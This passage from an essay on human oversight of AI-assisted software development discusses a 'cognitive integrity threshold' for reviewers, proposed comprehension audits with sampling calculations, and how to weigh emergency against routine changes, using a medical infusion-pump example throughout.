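The rule also doesn't require anyone to understand how changes combine. The deletions of the keypad check and the motor check were each fully understood, but by different people. A company could require someone to understand each release as a whole, but with hundreds of changes in a release, that person would need most of the other measures too.

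### The cognitive integrity threshold

None of these policies specifies how well people must understand the code. Willison (2026) describes a talk in which Geoffrey Litt argued that people need to understand code well enough to take part in developing it further with the model. This is a sensible standard for an author, but someone who signs off the release of a medical device may need other knowledge.

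Lin and colleagues define a "cognitive integrity threshold" as the least a person in a given role must understand to oversee AI-assisted work meaningfully. The person doesn't need to be able to do the work by hand. A software engineer could forget a language's syntax and still be above the threshold, as long as they can reason about what must always hold true in the system, how it can fail, and why its designers built it as they did.

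The threshold consists of three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. In the case of the pump, the reviewer would need to:

- **Verify.** She looks for evidence against the change, and notices that the alarm test can't tell her anything about starting the pump.
- **Reconstruct.** If a ward reports a pump that won't start, she can work back from the symptom to the shared setting under time pressure and without an AI's summary.
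- **Recognise limits.** She realises that she doesn't know how nurses use the pump when they move patients, and asks someone who does before she approves anything.

Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses below such a threshold instead of declining gradually. Their position paper offers no measurements of where the threshold lies or whether it exists, but there is some reason to expect a steep decline. Suppose that tracing a fault requires knowledge of five modules, and that a reviewer's chance of knowing each one equals the share of the system she understands. If she understands 90 percent of the system, she has a 59 percent chance of knowing all five. At 70 percent, the chance falls to 17 percent, and at 50 percent to 3 percent. She could therefore lose almost all her ability to trace faults while still understanding half the system, and she might not notice during ordinary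 work.

The checks they propose for software engineers may be more useful than the threshold itself. Working unaided, an engineer might find a planted fault, explain what must always be true in a piece of code, state the reasons for the code's design and then extend it, or trace the causes of a past incident. Planted faults could supply the evidence missing from studies of comments and approvals. The pump company could include the low-battery change in a practice set of ten changes and count how many reviewers predict its effect on the start-up routine. This would take each reviewer a few hours, and the company would have to keep the planted faults out of the mainline.

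If people in a role can't reach the threshold, making them responsible only determines whom the company will blame. Lin and colleagues recommend changing how those people work with AI, narrowing the role (for example by adding a second reviewer), or giving the responsibility to someone who can exercise it.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that would enforce such a minimum at the companies developing the most advanced AI. The audits test the people who made a "contribution", a meaningful piece of work such as a new component or a completed experiment. A contribution may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

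The auditors would ideally come from outside the company, have expert technical knowledge, and work inside it for months. They study the code, the designs and the history of a contribution without telling the people responsible. Then they call a meeting, with too little notice for anyone to learn the material from scratch. The company chooses who comes, but the auditors can require anyone who had a significant role to attend.

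The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display things but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to establish what the contributors understood at the time.

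The depth of understanding required depends on the topic.

| Depth | Topics | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, behaviour of the software, reasons for decisions along the way | At least one of them can adequately answer any question |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | At least one of them knows the findings well and has considered them with due care |
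| Limited | Inner workings of AI models, root causes of a model's behaviour | No more than people in the industry generally understand |

No one person has to know everything. At the pump company, a contributor who knew the alarm and another who knew the start-up routine might discover the connection in the meeting if asked what else reads the battery setting. However, auditors would probably never pick a one-line change to review.

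The auditors give one of three grades. Contributors pass if they have an acceptable understanding of everything examined, even with minor gaps. They get a conditional pass if they have a gap that is in a less critical part or results from a recent departure. A manager must then make sure they close it by a deadline. They fail if they have even one critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part.

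After a failure, work on the contribution stops, and the company may not release anything that depends on it, even internally, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. The same hold applies if the meeting doesn't take place in time. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release software, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. A review board hears appeals, but the restrictions stay in force until it decides. Results may not affect anyone's performance review, because the aim is to find gaps, not to punish people. If an expert leaves, people still building on that person's work get a fixed period to understand it, such as two months for an important system.

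The company can't audit everything, so the auditors take a sample. Suppose a share p of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 25 percent would fail an audit, the chance that at least one of 17 audits finds a failure is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or just over 99 percent. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach 99 percent.

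| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

All 17 audits can pass even if some contributions would fail. This happens 17 percent of the time if the true failure rate is 10 percent, and 42 percent of the time if it is 5 percent. The formula assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it only four times in five, a true rate of 25 percent looks like 20 percent, and they need 21 audits instead of 17. Failures may also cluster in a few teams, which a small sample could miss.

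Random sampling can reveal that people at a company have generally stopped understanding their work, the main danger Bodkin and colleagues have in mind. It offers little protection against a single dangerous change. If a company makes 200 contributions in a quarter and audits 17 at random, each has an 8.5 percent chance of being audited. Auditors can do better by deliberately choosing risky work. A pump maker that seldom releases software could instead test its team's understanding before every release.

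This proposal is untested. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature, and they consider wider use in software engineering a subject for research. They describe a possible three-month pilot in which two auditors would conduct 22 audits without binding consequences. It would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the company 150, not counting onboarding and access to its systems, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. One criterion of success is that two auditors grading separately agree at least 90 percent of the time. If the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, it couldn't show whether there were none or the audits were too weak to detect them.

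Even so, the prospect of an audit might change behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But companies under competitive pressure might weaken the audits, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access might hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory audits by outside auditors the company doesn't choose.

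### Emergency and routine changes

All these measures take time, and delay can injure people too. If a pump has a dangerous fault, patients keep using it while its maker studies the repair. More study is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

Suppose two extra weeks of study would cut the chance of releasing a harmful change from 5 percent to 1 percent, and a harmful release would injure ten patients before the company withdrew it. The study then prevents 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 injuries on average. Whether it is worth the wait depends on what the change is for. (All of these figures are invented.)

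| | Repair of a fault that causes overdoses | Earlier low-battery warning |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries for each week of delay | 1 | 0.01 |
| Injuries caused by waiting two weeks | 2 | 0.02 |
| Injuries prevented by the extra study | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Better choice | Release now | Wait |

The objection therefore applies to emergencies, but most changes aren't emergencies. A company can have a faster procedure for urgent repairs, in which the owners on both sides of an interface look at a minimal change immediately. The team then studies it fully within days, before anyone builds on it. If hospitals can use other pumps in the meantime, waiting does less harm, and the company can study the change for longer before releasing it.

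Engineers also need a working mental model of the system to restore an earlier version safely, even just to buy time. While Knight Capital's faulty server was sending out orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. According to the SEC's order, this made things worse, because the old Power Peg function was still on those servers and new orders began to activate it there too.

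Time spent on understanding routine changes also makes emergency repairs faster. One practitioner compared a ten-minute fix by someone who knows the system with a four-hour investigation by people who don't, and a fast procedure can't remove that delay. Limiting the number of open changes also helps. At Uber's conflict rate of 5 percent per pair of changes, and assuming the risks are independent, an urgent repair has a 34 percent chance of conflicting with at least one of eight pending changes, but only a 10 percent chance if two are pending.

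Managers may be tempted to call ordinary work urgent. If 12 of the 40 weekly changes took the fast route, the owners would have 52 changes to study the following week and time for only 40. The company could count how often teams use the route and require a named person to state what harm a delay would cause. For the low-battery warning, that person would have to explain why nurses who had managed with fifteen minutes' notice couldn't do so for another two weeks.
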